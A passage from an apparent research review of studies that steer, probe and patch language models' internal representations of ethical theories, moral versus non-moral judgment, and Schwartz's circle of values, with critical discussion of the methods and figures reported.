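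Even the moderate gain depends partly on which judge scores it. The judges disagree about some edits to Llama and OLMo, including pushes towards the Kantian side along d, which have a zero or negative effect by the second judge's scores. It is therefore uncertain whether the remedy works in both directions.

The direction itself doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Xu and Sun also tested an ideal vector for each dilemma, the exact difference between the model's states under the two instructions, but it did no better than the average vector. They then ran the model on the neutral prompt and replaced the last token's state at every layer with its state from a prompt asking for Kantian or utilitarian reasoning. This exactly reproduces the prompted model's probabilities for the first word of the answer. The rest of the answer still showed almost no difference between the theories, with a specificity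 within 0.02 of zero in all three models.

From the second word on, the model's attention heads still draw on the tokens of a neutral prompt, which lacks the instruction that a real Kantian prompt would include. *Shingeki no Features* finds a similar shortfall in Gemma 3 4B, where steering along the average direction for a moral framing reproduces less than 5% of the framing's effect on judgment.

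### Tone vectors that pass

A test that every vector fails could be too hard, so Xu and Sun checked it with vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built by the same method. The two tone vectors have cosines of 0.2 to 0.5 with each other, so the specific part keeps 25 to 40% of the squared length. At twice the natural norm, their average specificity was 0.28 in Llama, 0.22 in OLMo and 0.28 in Qwen, well above 1/12. With the second judge, the values were 0.27, 0.18 and 0.23. Each vector moved answers towards its own tone, and the pair had between a quarter and four tenths of the effect of asking for the tone.

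This shows that single-layer steering can separate two competitors and that the test can detect the separation. The pair that separates is also the one whose vectors overlap less, as the geometry would suggest. But this is only one comparison, and tone differs from ethical theory in other ways. A model can express optimism in almost any sentence, whereas it expresses an ethical theory through what its arguments appeal to. Testing several pairs with a range of cosine similarities would show whether overlap predicts specificity in general.

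### Calibrated control of the named framework

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, claim much finer control over a model's balance between the same two theories. Their method sets a model to, say, 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological, and the answers follow the setting closely. They tested three older models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Yi-1.5 6B, on 495 everyday conflicts from Reddit.

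The first stage searches for layers where the same attention heads are used for both theories but the neurons after them differ between the two. To favour utilitarianism, it reduces what the shared heads pass to the neurons used only for deontology. The table gives the average probability of naming utilitarianism, as a share of the probability of naming either theory.

| Model | Unsteered | Set to utilitarian | Set to deontological |
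|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Most of these shifts are large and in the intended direction. The exception is Vicuna's utilitarian setting, which makes the model name utilitarianism less often. This reversal appears in the average over all the conflicts, so it is worse than the reversals Tan and colleagues found on single questions.

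The second stage provides the percentages. From answers produced in the first stage, Yuan and colleagues compute a utilitarian direction p and a deontological direction q at each chosen layer. They then move each hidden state h by the smallest amount that gives its positions along p and q the requested balance. With a = q − p and the scaling constant they used, the shift is

Δh = [log(α_D/α_U) − a · h] a / ‖a‖²,

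where α_D and α_U are the requested shares. For example, let p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and h = (3, 2). The state leans utilitarian, and the formula converts its positions, 3 and 2, into shares of 73% and 27%. For an even split, log(α_D/α_U) is zero, a · h is −1 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the shift is (−0.5, 0.5) and the new state is (2.5, 2.5). A state that already has the right balance stays where it is. This is an improvement on a fixed dose, which pushes every input equally hard.

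With steering, the observed share of utilitarianism differed from the requested share by an average of 2.2 percentage points in Llama 2, 4.7 in Vicuna and 8.6 in Yi, across eleven settings from 0 to 100%. For Vicuna, Yuan and colleagues had to add a correction that first forces the model to one side or the other. Writing the percentages into the prompt instead worked badly between the extremes. Llama 2 gave 3% when asked for 30% utilitarian and 91% when asked for 70%. But prompting was almost perfect at 0 and 100%, so a user who wants only one theory gains nothing from steering.

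The readout is much narrower than the one Xu and Sun use. The prompt requires each reason to begin with "From a" followed by the name of a theory, and the score is the probability of that name. The method also assigns neurons to a theory by how well they align with the model's output vector for the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology", and it computes p and q from answers that contain these words. A method that mainly controlled which word the model writes would do very well on this measure. The required format also puts the verdict before the reason, so the named theory may only label a decision the model has already made.

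Two further experiments test more than which theory the answer names. In the first, people read 100 answers from each of two models and judged whether the reason fitted the theory named. It did in 81% of cases for Llama 2 and 85% for Vicuna. This could happen because the name acts as a short prompt for the rest of the sentence. That would still be a useful kind of control, but the study would have needed the same judgments for unsteered answers to show that steering adds anything to it.

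The answer options in the second experiment don't name either theory. Llama 2 chose between principle A, never to violate individual rights or duties, and principle B, to maximise welfare even at the expense of a right. It chose B 73% of the time at a setting of 70% and 35% of the time at a setting of 40%. This is the best evidence that the method affects something more general than the theories' names. However, the model answered only a single question, 495 times with some randomness, and B was always the utilitarian option. Steering towards the letter B could produce the same figures, and swapping the letters would control for this.

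These results are consistent with the competing-target test, because Yuan and colleagues steer with a contrast between the two theories, as Xu and Sun do when they use d, and compute it in a way that suppresses what the theories share. The results also support the suspicion about vectors from instructions. When the researchers took the directions from answers to prompts that named a theory, Llama 2 was still 81% utilitarian at a setting of 20%, and 50% at a setting of zero.

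The competing-target experiment doesn't refute Yuan and colleagues' method either. Xu and Sun push along d at one layer, whereas Yuan and colleagues edit 25 of Llama 2's 32 layers at every token, by an amount that depends on the state. A fair comparison would apply Yuan and colleagues' method to free-text answers without the required opening and score the answers on each theory. The current measure divides one probability by the sum of the two, so it can't detect an answer that applies both theories more strongly.

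### Probes that partly track benchmark templates

The shared component raises the question of whether models represent ethical theories separately at all. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) argue that they do, to a degree. In six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, they trained one probe for each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark (deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common sense) and tested it on the others. They reason that if a model had a single scale from bad to good, every probe should transfer equally well. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the deontology probe was right on 67% of virtue questions, while the common-sense probe was right on 51% of justice questions, which is about chance.

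Differences between the datasets could produce the same pattern. The utilitarianism questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant, and the deontology questions ask whether an act or excuse is acceptable. A probe that learned the phrasing of one dataset would also transfer well to datasets with similar phrasing and badly to the rest. Xu and colleagues later found evidence of this. When they reworded the questions without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with their predictions on the original questions. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. This is a reason to repeat Yuan and colleagues' two-principle question with the option letters swapped, especially because they chose their attention heads with probes trained on the same benchmark.

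Xu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the deontology and utilitarianism probes predicts unstable answers. They sampled ten answers per question and measured how much the choices varied. Disagreement correlated with this variation at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. Xu and colleagues caution that difficult questions may cause both the disagreement and the variation. The probes are also sensitive to wording, so they can disagree about a question that involves no conflict between duty and welfare.

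## One direction for moral and non-moral judgments

Liga and colleagues found that 14 language models use largely the same internal parts to judge a theft, a rude remark and a careless shortcut. They compared moral judgments with judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence, which most steering studies don't do. A single vector shifts all of these judgments together. The models also represent whether a question is a moral one, but this information adds only a few per cent to the verdict.

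### Moral content, judgment in general, or the word "morally"

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that changes whether a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The head may respond to moral content, to the judging of conduct by any kind of norm, or to the word "morally". The prompt can't separate these explanations because all three are present in it.

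Liga and colleagues therefore used pairs of short phrases that differ by only one to three tokens. A language model drafted the candidate pairs. The table gives one pair of each kind, with dots where the two versions differ.

| Standard | Shared words | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
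| Manners | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Taste | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
| Evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| None | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

For each of 242 pairs, five annotators who did not know the intended categories judged which version was better and which standards were at stake. The 227 pairs that met the conditions for inclusion were of three kinds: 80 moral pairs, 107 about prudence, manners, taste or evidence (the "normative" pairs), and 40 descriptive pairs in which nobody's conduct is at issue. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the normative pairs 0.2.

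Every phrase appears once followed by "is morally" and once followed by "is". Each prompt starts with the same two sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad, to get the model to continue with a word of approval or disapproval. If a head responds to moral content, it should matter more on moral than on normative pairs, whether or not "morally" is in the prompt. If it responds to judgments in general, it should matter equally on both. If it responds to the word "morally", it should matter on every kind of pair when the prompt includes that word and very little otherwise.

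### Copying one head's output

The readout is a score: the total probability of 14 positive next words ("acceptable", "good", "right") minus that of 14 negative ones ("unacceptable", "bad", "wrong"). The gap is the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one. To find the heads that produce the gap, Liga and colleagues use activation patching, the copying between ordinary runs described in the opening section. With invented numbers, it works like this:

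1. Run the model on the phrase about comforting a child and store the output of every attention head at every token. The score is 0.10.
2. Run it on the phrase about mocking a child. The score is −0.50, so the gap is 0.60.
3. Run the phrase about mocking again, but replace one head's output at every token with its stored output. The score is now −0.43, so this head has an effect of 0.07.
4. Repeat the third step for every other head, one at a time.

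Both versions of a pair have the same number of tokens, so each stored output has an exact counterpart to replace.

The raw effects are misleading because they can also reflect how the prompts are worded. In a first search, Liga and colleagues compared 73 earlier moral pairs with 32 descriptive pairs, which had different endings and answer words. In Llama-3.2-1B, almost every head had a smaller effect on the descriptive pairs, and the difference was significant for 442 of the 512 heads. By this measure, nearly the whole model would count as moral. In a trial with normative pairs that also ended in "is morally", the average effect was nearly the same as on moral pairs.

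They therefore convert each head's effect on a pair into a share of the total:

share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ |effect of each head|.

If four heads have effects of 0.07, 0.02, −0.01 and 0 on a moral pair, their shares of the total absolute effect are 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. If their effects on a pair about manners are 0.035, 0.01, −0.005 and 0, the shares are the same. The first head looks twice as important for morality as for manners when measured by raw effect, but equally important for both when measured by share.

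### Equal shares for every norm

Liga and colleagues kept the ten heads in each model whose effects differed most between moral and descriptive pairs in the first search, and tested them on the 227 new pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of these heads' share on moral pairs to their share on normative pairs was 1.00, pooled over the 14 models (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range they had decided to treat as too close to 1 to matter before running the models on the new pairs.

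This result is stronger because the heads came from a search on moral pairs, which should push the ratio above 1 even if the heads are not specific to morality.

The word "morally" doesn't explain the heads either. Without it, they still carry four to five times the share of ten random heads.

The equality is better supported for the models as a group than for any single model. Without "morally", the ratio ranges from 0.70 in the base Qwen2.5-7B to 1.08 in the base Llama-3.2-1B, and the interval lies entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 in only five models. When the prompt is just the phrase and "is morally", without the two opening sentences or a change of cue, the pooled ratio rises to 1.12. Most of this slight difference in favor of moral pairs remains when "socially" replaces "morally" (1.08).

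Even "judgment by a norm" is too narrow a description of what the ten heads do. They carry about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive pairs, but this may not show that they specialise in judging conduct, because the normative pairs are about people and the descriptive pairs are all about things. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad simply happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carry exactly the same share of the effect on these pairs as on normative pairs. With it, the share is halfway between those for normative pairs and for pairs about things. The heads seem to contribute to nearly any kind of evaluation, and somewhat more when the phrase is about a person.

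An equal share doesn't prove an identical computation, because a head outputs a vector and could pass on different information about theft and about rudeness. This happens to some extent, since a classifier given only the combined output of the ten heads identifies which of the five standards a pair falls under in 83% of cases, compared with 20% by guessing. But it does equally well with the output of ten random heads, so this information is spread through the model and is not specific to the heads that carry the verdict.

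### The cost of removing the heads

Patching shows that a head can change a verdict, but not that the model depends on that head. To test dependence, Liga and colleagues replaced the outputs of all ten heads with their averages over many prompts, which removes whatever the heads contribute about the particular phrase. The table gives the median reduction in the gap over the 14 models. The last column counts the models in which removing the ten heads shrank the gap on moral pairs more than removing any of 20 random sets of ten heads did.

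| Prompt | Moral pairs | Normative pairs | Random heads | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences, phrase, "is morally" | 28% | 34% | 2–3% | 11 |
| Opening sentences, phrase, "is" | 26% | 30% | 2% | 9 |
| Phrase, "is" | 24% | 22% | 3% | 13 |
| Phrase, "is socially" | 37% | 35% | 3–4% | 14 |
| A question whether the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% | 3–4% | 11 |
| A choice between the two versions, labelled A and B | 24% | 21% | 5–7% | 6 |
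| A question about which option contains a given word | 7% | 6% | 5–6% | 3 |

In the first five rows, the gap is the difference in log-odds between positive and negative words, which allows a comparison even where the model rarely produces either. Throughout, the loss is about as large on normative pairs as on moral pairs. It also appears when the prompt contains only the phrase and "is", so the heads don't depend on a request for a verdict.

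The results are less clear when models choose between A and B. The median loss is similar, but the loss exceeds that from every random set in only six models. In two of these, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, removing the heads also destroys the ability to find a given word in one of the options, so the damage there has little to do with evaluation. The circuit therefore matters reliably when a model expresses a judgment in words such as "good" and "wrong", but only in some models when it picks an option.

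Liga and colleagues also tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the two groups' average scores by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. So the result holds for sentences from another source. But all the scenarios are moral, so this test can't show whether the heads are specific to morality.

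The models still told most of the scenarios apart after the removal. In the prompt ending in "This is morally", the chance that a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%. The removal cut the difference by more than a third, which made the verdicts much less emphatic but barely changed their order. The rest of the judgment must come from other parts of the model, including some heads that the first search missed. On the same probability score, removing the ten heads with the largest shares takes away a median of 41% of the gap on moral pairs, compared with 23% for the original ten.

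### One step along the shared vector

The steering experiment adds a vector instead of removing a component. At three depths in each model, Liga and colleagues computed the average difference in the last token's hidden state between the better and worse versions of half of the moral and normative pairs. They then added this vector to the other half, and to the descriptive pairs, at half, one and two times its original length. At its original length, the vector is a dose of one natural norm, at least twice the largest dose in Xu and Sun's main experiment.

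At three quarters of the model's depth, one step raised the scores of both versions by 40 to 240% of the gap between them, and usually by 70 to 150%. This happened for moral, normative and descriptive pairs in all 14 models, with and without the word "morally". In the invented example, a step equal to the gap raises mocking a child from −0.50 to 0.10, where comforting a child began, and raises comforting from 0.10 to 0.70. The vector makes the model approve of everything more without making it better at telling kindness from cruelty.

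Vectors computed from moral pairs alone and from normative pairs alone have cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 at this depth, so steering along one mostly steers along the other. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors overlap in a similar way, but their shared part came mainly from a request to apply a framework, whereas here it is approval. A vector that contrasts good with bad acts will therefore contain mostly general approval unless the comparison set cancels it. Yu and colleagues' subtraction of breaches of social norms should do this for their foundation vectors.

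The steering evidence alone makes it hard to rule out a simpler explanation, that the vector only makes "good" more likely than "bad", whatever came before. All the pairs share the same 28 answer words, and three quarters of the way through the model, the last token's state already reflects the coming word. But moral and normative pairs share processing before the model chooses a word. The ten heads play the same part for both kinds of pair, and they directly contribute only about 2% of the final difference between positive and negative words, so they influence the verdict almost entirely through later components.

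Liga and colleagues report the steering effect as an average over pairs, so some pairs may still move the wrong way, as many inputs do in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

### Moral value in ratings of grammar and price

If moral and non-moral evaluation share machinery, moral content may affect judgments it is irrelevant to. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found this effect in models' ratings of grammar. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.46, and several other open-weight models showed a similar pattern. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop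 and 9.29 to one about funding clean water projects.

The correlation remained after statistically controlling for how predictable each sentence was, which tested whether rare wording might be lowering both ratings. The closed models tested did not show this effect on grammar judgments.

For economic value, Cho and colleagues added a cheap or expensive object, such as a watch, to each sentence. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with the actual prices. This is weaker evidence than the grammar result because the models rated whole sentences, and a sentence about donating a kidney can reasonably suggest great value even if it mentions a cheap watch.

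In both experiments, moral content changed ratings of grammar and price, while grammatical errors and prices hardly changed moral ratings. A shared evaluation would not by itself predict this asymmetry, but it could produce it if moral content moves the shared part of the hidden state much further than a grammatical error does. Liga and colleagues found a difference of this kind between their pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the typical gap was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for normative pairs and 0.37 for descriptive pairs. Without the word, the three gaps were nearly equal.

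Cho and colleagues then intervened on a morality vector, the average state for good acts minus the average state for bad ones. Plain removal gave unreliable results in their validation tests, so they reversed the state's position along the vector:

h′ = h − 2(h · v)v.

They report that this repaired the conflation. If the model used one direction for both moral and grammatical verdicts, reversing it should have made the grammar ratings worse. So the sharing has limits, which probably depend on the type of question. Liga and colleagues read every verdict from words like "good" and "bad", which apply to all five standards, while Cho and colleagues told the model which kind of value to rate. A model may use one general evaluation when the question is vague and partly separate the standards when the question specifies one.

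### Features that follow the word "morally"

The explanation that failed for the heads works for sparse autoencoders, the networks that break hidden states into features. Liga and colleagues searched 14 of them for features that separate moral from neutral prompts and found between 37 and 222 in each. But the moral prompts ended in "is morally", and most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically".

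These features respond mainly to the word at the position where the researchers measure them. On the new pairs, they were 70 to 99% as active for a phrase about the harvest followed by "is morally" as for a moral phrase with the same ending. Without "morally", their activity on moral phrases dropped to between 1 and 33% of its level with the word. Replacing "morally" with "ethically" kept about four fifths of the activity, "socially" half and "logically" a third. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect.

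A researcher who saw only the original prompts would have had good statistical reasons to call these features moral. Changing one word of the control prompts would have exposed the error. However, we can infer little from this result about what else the models contain, because these autoencoders describe the difference between two versions of a pair poorly. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 autoencoders reconstructed this difference less accurately than a constant prediction of zero difference.

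### The specifically moral contribution

The models can usually identify which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues gave them five examples and had them complete the phrase "is a matter of", the most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92% of the prompts.

The information is also present when the prompt doesn't ask for it. To find it, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, a linear approximation of the model's remaining layers that estimates which words an intermediate hidden state is leading towards. For each word, the lens also gives the direction to move the hidden state to make that word more likely. The category direction favours the words for morality over the words for the other standards. Because it comes from those words and not from the pairs, the researchers could not have accidentally fitted it to the test data.

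In seven of eight models with at most three billion parameters, removing or replacing this direction at the last token reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11%, as mentioned in the opening section. The gap on normative pairs fell about half as much or not at all, and the gap on descriptive pairs fell by at most 2%. Each model was tested with several interventions at three depths, so repeated testing could have inflated the count. But when the prompt contained "morally", the same tests found a fall specific to moral pairs in only one model, so repeated testing is unlikely to explain the result in seven.

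These results suggest a general evaluation to which the moral category is one small input. One way to picture it is

gap on a moral pair = (1 + k) × general gap,

where k is the contribution of the category. If the general gap is 0.57 and k is 0.05, the full gap is about 0.60, and removing the category takes away roughly 5% of it. The formula multiplies because an input that added the same amount to the scores of both versions would cancel when one subtracts them. The category must either amplify the difference between comforting and mocking or be more strongly present in one of the two, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

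The true contribution could be larger than 2 to 11%. The researchers removed one direction at one token and one layer, which is a weak test for the same reason as in Shi's experiment on framing. The lens is also an approximation and may miss part of what the model represents about the standard.

It is less certain that the contribution is strictly moral. Moral pairs also differ from the others in subject matter, so Liga and colleagues wrote 35 "twins" whose two members use nearly the same words but involve different standards. One twin compares driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. The non-moral member usually concerns only the agent's own interest, though in a few twins it concerns evidence. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral member in about 90% of the twins, so the models represent more than the topic. In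 four Llama models, a few hundred neurons had seemed specific to moral verdicts, because removing them lowered the gap on moral pairs by 5 to 9% and left the other pairs nearly unchanged. But on the twins, removing them from Llama-3.2-1B lowered the gap by 5.9% for the moral member and 5.4% for the other. These neurons respond much more to a situation, such as an unfastened seatbelt, than to whose safety is at stake. Removing the category direction on the twins would test its effect in the same way.

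Adding a category vector gives a different result from removing the lens direction. This vector is the average state for moral phrases minus the average for normative ones. In the prompt "is a matter of", adding one step of the vector made the words for morality 6 to 39 percentage points more likely in every model, as its name suggests it should. But in the prompt that asks for a judgment without the word "morally", it lowered the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases alike, by 5 to 51% of the gap per step. Adding the vector seems to have an effect like mild disapproval, probably because moral content in these phrases has a negative tone.

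This may help explain what Reblitz-Richardson's six foundation directions have in common. They contrast moral with neutral sentences, so they resemble the category vector more than the approval vector, and part of what they share could be the same negative tone. Comparing them with directions for manners or prudence would test this.

### From short phrases to dilemmas and conduct

The evidence for a shared circuit comes from phrases of a few words in which one version is plainly better, and annotators almost never disagreed about which. A specifically moral process might matter only when considerations conflict, as when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, each setting two moral foundations against each other, and measured how much of each dilemma's direction lies in the plane of its two foundation directions. The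 overlap was 2.7 times that for mismatched foundations, but most of the direction lay outside the plane. Dilemmas may therefore contain something that simple violations lack. However, the texts could also just differ in style, and a probe can't show that the model uses the direction it finds.

The models are also small, with one to 14 billion parameters. The pattern is similar across this range and in all three model families, which makes it more likely to hold in somewhat larger models. But it is weak evidence about models that are many times larger and have had much more training in reasoning.

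Half of the 14 models had further training to follow instructions, but Liga and colleagues gave them plain text to continue, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. The distribution of effects over heads is nearly the same before and after this training, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 in six of seven models, so the training leaves the circuit largely in place. In a conversation, these models might add learned refusals or cautions that a sentence fragment never triggers.

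The models still depend on the shared components for moral judgment, as the losses on moral pairs and ETHICS scenarios show. But the sharing undermines the label "moral" and the hope of steering moral verdicts alone. Steering a model along this vector to make it condemn theft should also make it harsher about rude guests and poor harvests. Information about the moral category makes a small contribution, but it can still decide a verdict. If an act scores 0.01 with that information and −0.02 without it, the difference of 0.03 determines whether the model approves.

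## Steering one value or motive changes others

A steering vector for one value usually changes a model's answers about other values. Because people's values are connected, a vector that captured one value should also move neighbouring values in a predictable pattern, although researchers who want precise control treat these changes as errors. There is moderate evidence for such a pattern when the vectors come from average differences between hidden states, and almost none when researchers optimise the vectors to change the output. In an experiment on motives, strong steering moved some ratings in the opposite direction from what a coherent model of people would predict.

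### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle according to the motives behind them. Neighbouring values support each other, and values on opposite sides conflict because an act that serves one tends to frustrate the other. In *Changing, priming, and acting on values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) found that changing one set of people's values made compatible values more important to them and opposing values less important. A language model that represented values as people do should respond to steering in the same way.

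Abootorabi and colleagues use a version of the circle with 20 values, so neighbours are 18 degrees apart. If two values hold positions b and b′, the theory predicts a similarity of

T = cos(k × 18°), where k = min(|b − b′|, 20 − |b − b′|)

is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. Independent thought is at position 1 and caring for one's own group at position 16. They are 15 steps apart one way and 5 the other, so k is 5, the angle is 90 degrees, and the predicted similarity is 0. Achievement and dominance are neighbours, with a similarity of 0.95. Achievement and being dependable are ten steps apart, with a similarity of −1.

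Human values also fit the circle only approximately. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, a 2012 paper on 19 of these values, reports that the data "largely" support the predicted order. So even a model that represented human values perfectly would not match the formula exactly.

### From arguments to vectors

The dataset has 26,428 items. Each contains a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value, and an answer meant to be neutral about it. Most items come from a collection of 9,324 arguments on politics, religion and other topics, which crowdworkers labelled with the values they appeal to. Abootorabi and colleagues turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used its supporting premise as the answer that expresses the value, and had a language model write the neutral answer. The other 911 items come from psychological questionnaires. In a manual check of 100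 generated answers, 89 were valid.

For each value, they sampled 200 items, using 180 to build a vector and 20 to test it. They then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, computed the cosine between the vectors in each of the 190 pairs, and compared these cosines with the predicted similarities.

The subtraction removes whatever the vectors share, such as a preference for answers that argue from some value or other. Afterwards the cosines must average close to zero, so some must be negative. Two opposing values can therefore have a negative cosine even though their original vectors, which are the ones used for steering, point in similar directions.

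### Similar success with and without the circle

The table shows how much each method increased, in percentage points, the share of questions on which the model chose the value's own answer. It also shows how well each method's vectors matched the circle, measured by rank correlation. Both models are base versions.

| Method | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Match, Llama-3.1-8B |
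|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 11.7 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 0.50 |
| Difference of sparse features | 10.0 | 0.51 | 19.9 | 0.42 |
| Rotation towards the mean difference | 9.4 | 0.40 | 17.6 | 0.49 |
| Many small steps along a classifier's gradient | 9.7 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| Vector optimised for the answer | 9.6 | 0.11 | 6.0 | −0.05 |
| Vector optimised on preferences | 8.9 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.11 |
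| Imitation of one training step | 5.5 | 0.03 | 7.5 | −0.04 |
| No steering (ordinary hidden states) | – | 0.22 | – | 0.24 |

The first four methods start from the positions of the hidden states for the two answers. The next three optimise vectors using only the model's output, and these vectors match the circle less well than the model's ordinary hidden states do. In Qwen, two of these three steer about as well as the methods based on hidden states. In Llama, most of the methods based on hidden states steer much better, so the claim of equal performance holds mainly for Qwen. The fourth method allows a fair comparison in Llama, because its gain is as small as the optimised vectors' gains but it still matches the circle to some degree.

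A correlation of 0.51 is far from a full match. The linear correlation is also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation among the cosines. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, exaggerates the certainty because it was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although they come from only 20 vectors. A better test would be to shuffle the names of the values many times and recompute the correlation each time. The estimates also depend on details of the set-up. For the difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B, Abootorabi and colleagues report 0.50 in one comparison and 0.37 in another.

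Larger models match the circle better. With the difference of means, the correlation rises from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the nine-billion-parameter model. Instruction tuning weakens the match. In the nine-billion-parameter model, it lowers the best correlation from 0.51 to 0.33 and the difference-of-means correlation from 0.46 to 0.24. The methods differ in a similar way on Moral Foundations Theory, where only those based on hidden states clearly group the foundations into the theory's two families.

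### Arguments with several labels

The way annotators labelled the arguments could produce part of the circle. The 9,324 arguments yielded 25,517 items, or about 2.7 values per argument, so the same text is often an example of several values. Annotators probably give an argument neighbouring values more often than opposing ones. The vectors for neighbouring values would then be similar because they come partly from the same texts, even if the model did not represent how values relate.

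Abootorabi and colleagues checked this with a new sample that favours arguments with a single label. In Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse features and from 0.46 to 0.32 for the difference of means. In Llama, the correlation for the difference of means fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. About half of the arguments in the new sample still had several labels, so a sample with fewer of these might lower the correlations further. But shared texts can't easily explain the gap between methods, since the optimised vectors come from the same texts and their correlations in the new sample are at most 0.07. The gap also remained after they reworded all the questions and answers.

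### Why the target score can't identify the vector

A vector can therefore make a model choose a value's answers without having the relations to other values that the theory expects. Optimisation rewards any vector that changes the output, and many different vectors do. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general reason. For small pushes, the change in the output is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each number in the hidden state. If some other vector u has no effect on the output, so that Ju = 0, then

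J(v + u) = Jv,

and v and v + u steer equally well. In the opening section's example, the verdict was 4 times the first number minus 3 times the second. A push of (1, 0) raises it by 4, and so does a push of (4, 4), because the two differ by (3, 4), which the verdict ignores.

Their experiments support this less firmly than the algebra does. For each of five traits, such as politeness and formality, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two vectors built in different ways. The cosines between the paired vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet texts steered with either vector got similar scores for the trait. But they compared the steered texts with each other, so the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, which is a plausible explanation for the pair with a cosine of −0.54.

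The algebra also suggests that cosines between vectors can mislead, because an optimised vector might contain the value's direction plus a large inert part that obscures its relation to other vectors. The inert part would not hide the vector's effects on answers about other values, so measuring those effects is the better test.

### Effects on the other nineteen values

Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and recorded how accuracy changed on each of the other 19, which gives 380 effects per method. Because some vectors are stronger than others and some values are easier to raise, they subtracted from each effect the average for its vector and the average for the value it acts on. They averaged the corrected effects at each distance, from one step to ten, and measured how steadily these ten averages fall as the distance grows. A score of 1 means the average falls at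 every step.

The methods based on hidden states score between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama. The optimised vectors score between 0.08 and 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama. The higher scores are good evidence that steering one value affects nearby values more favourably than distant ones. The lower scores are much less informative because, with only ten averages, a random order gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.33. The weakest hidden-state method's score of 0.33 in Qwen could therefore easily be chance. The individual effects are also noisy, because each value has only 20 test questions and a single changed answer changes the result by five percentage points.

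Abootorabi and colleagues say that steering with the better methods suppresses opposing values. The corrected effects don't establish this. Suppose steering towards benevolence raises accuracy on universalism by 12 points, on security by 8 and on power by 4. If all three values are equally easy to raise, subtracting the average of 8 leaves +4, 0 and −4, so power appears to be suppressed although it rose. In people, opposing values became less important, rather than just rising less. The uncorrected effects would show whether this also happens in models.

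They also argue that a vector's match with the circle predicts its effects on other values better than its success on the target value does. Across seven methods and two models, one measure of coherent transfer has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the match and 0.78 with success. With 14 data points, this difference is too small to show which predicts better. On a second measure, which uses Schwartz's groups of values instead of the circle, the two correlations differ by 0.18.

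### Spillover as an error to correct

By contrast, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, want an answer about climate policy to emphasise, say, social justice without also changing how much of it is about technology, factual accuracy or future generations. To cancel the overlap between the values' directions, which all have length one, they put the cosines between these directions in a matrix G and replace the requested weights w with G⁻¹w.

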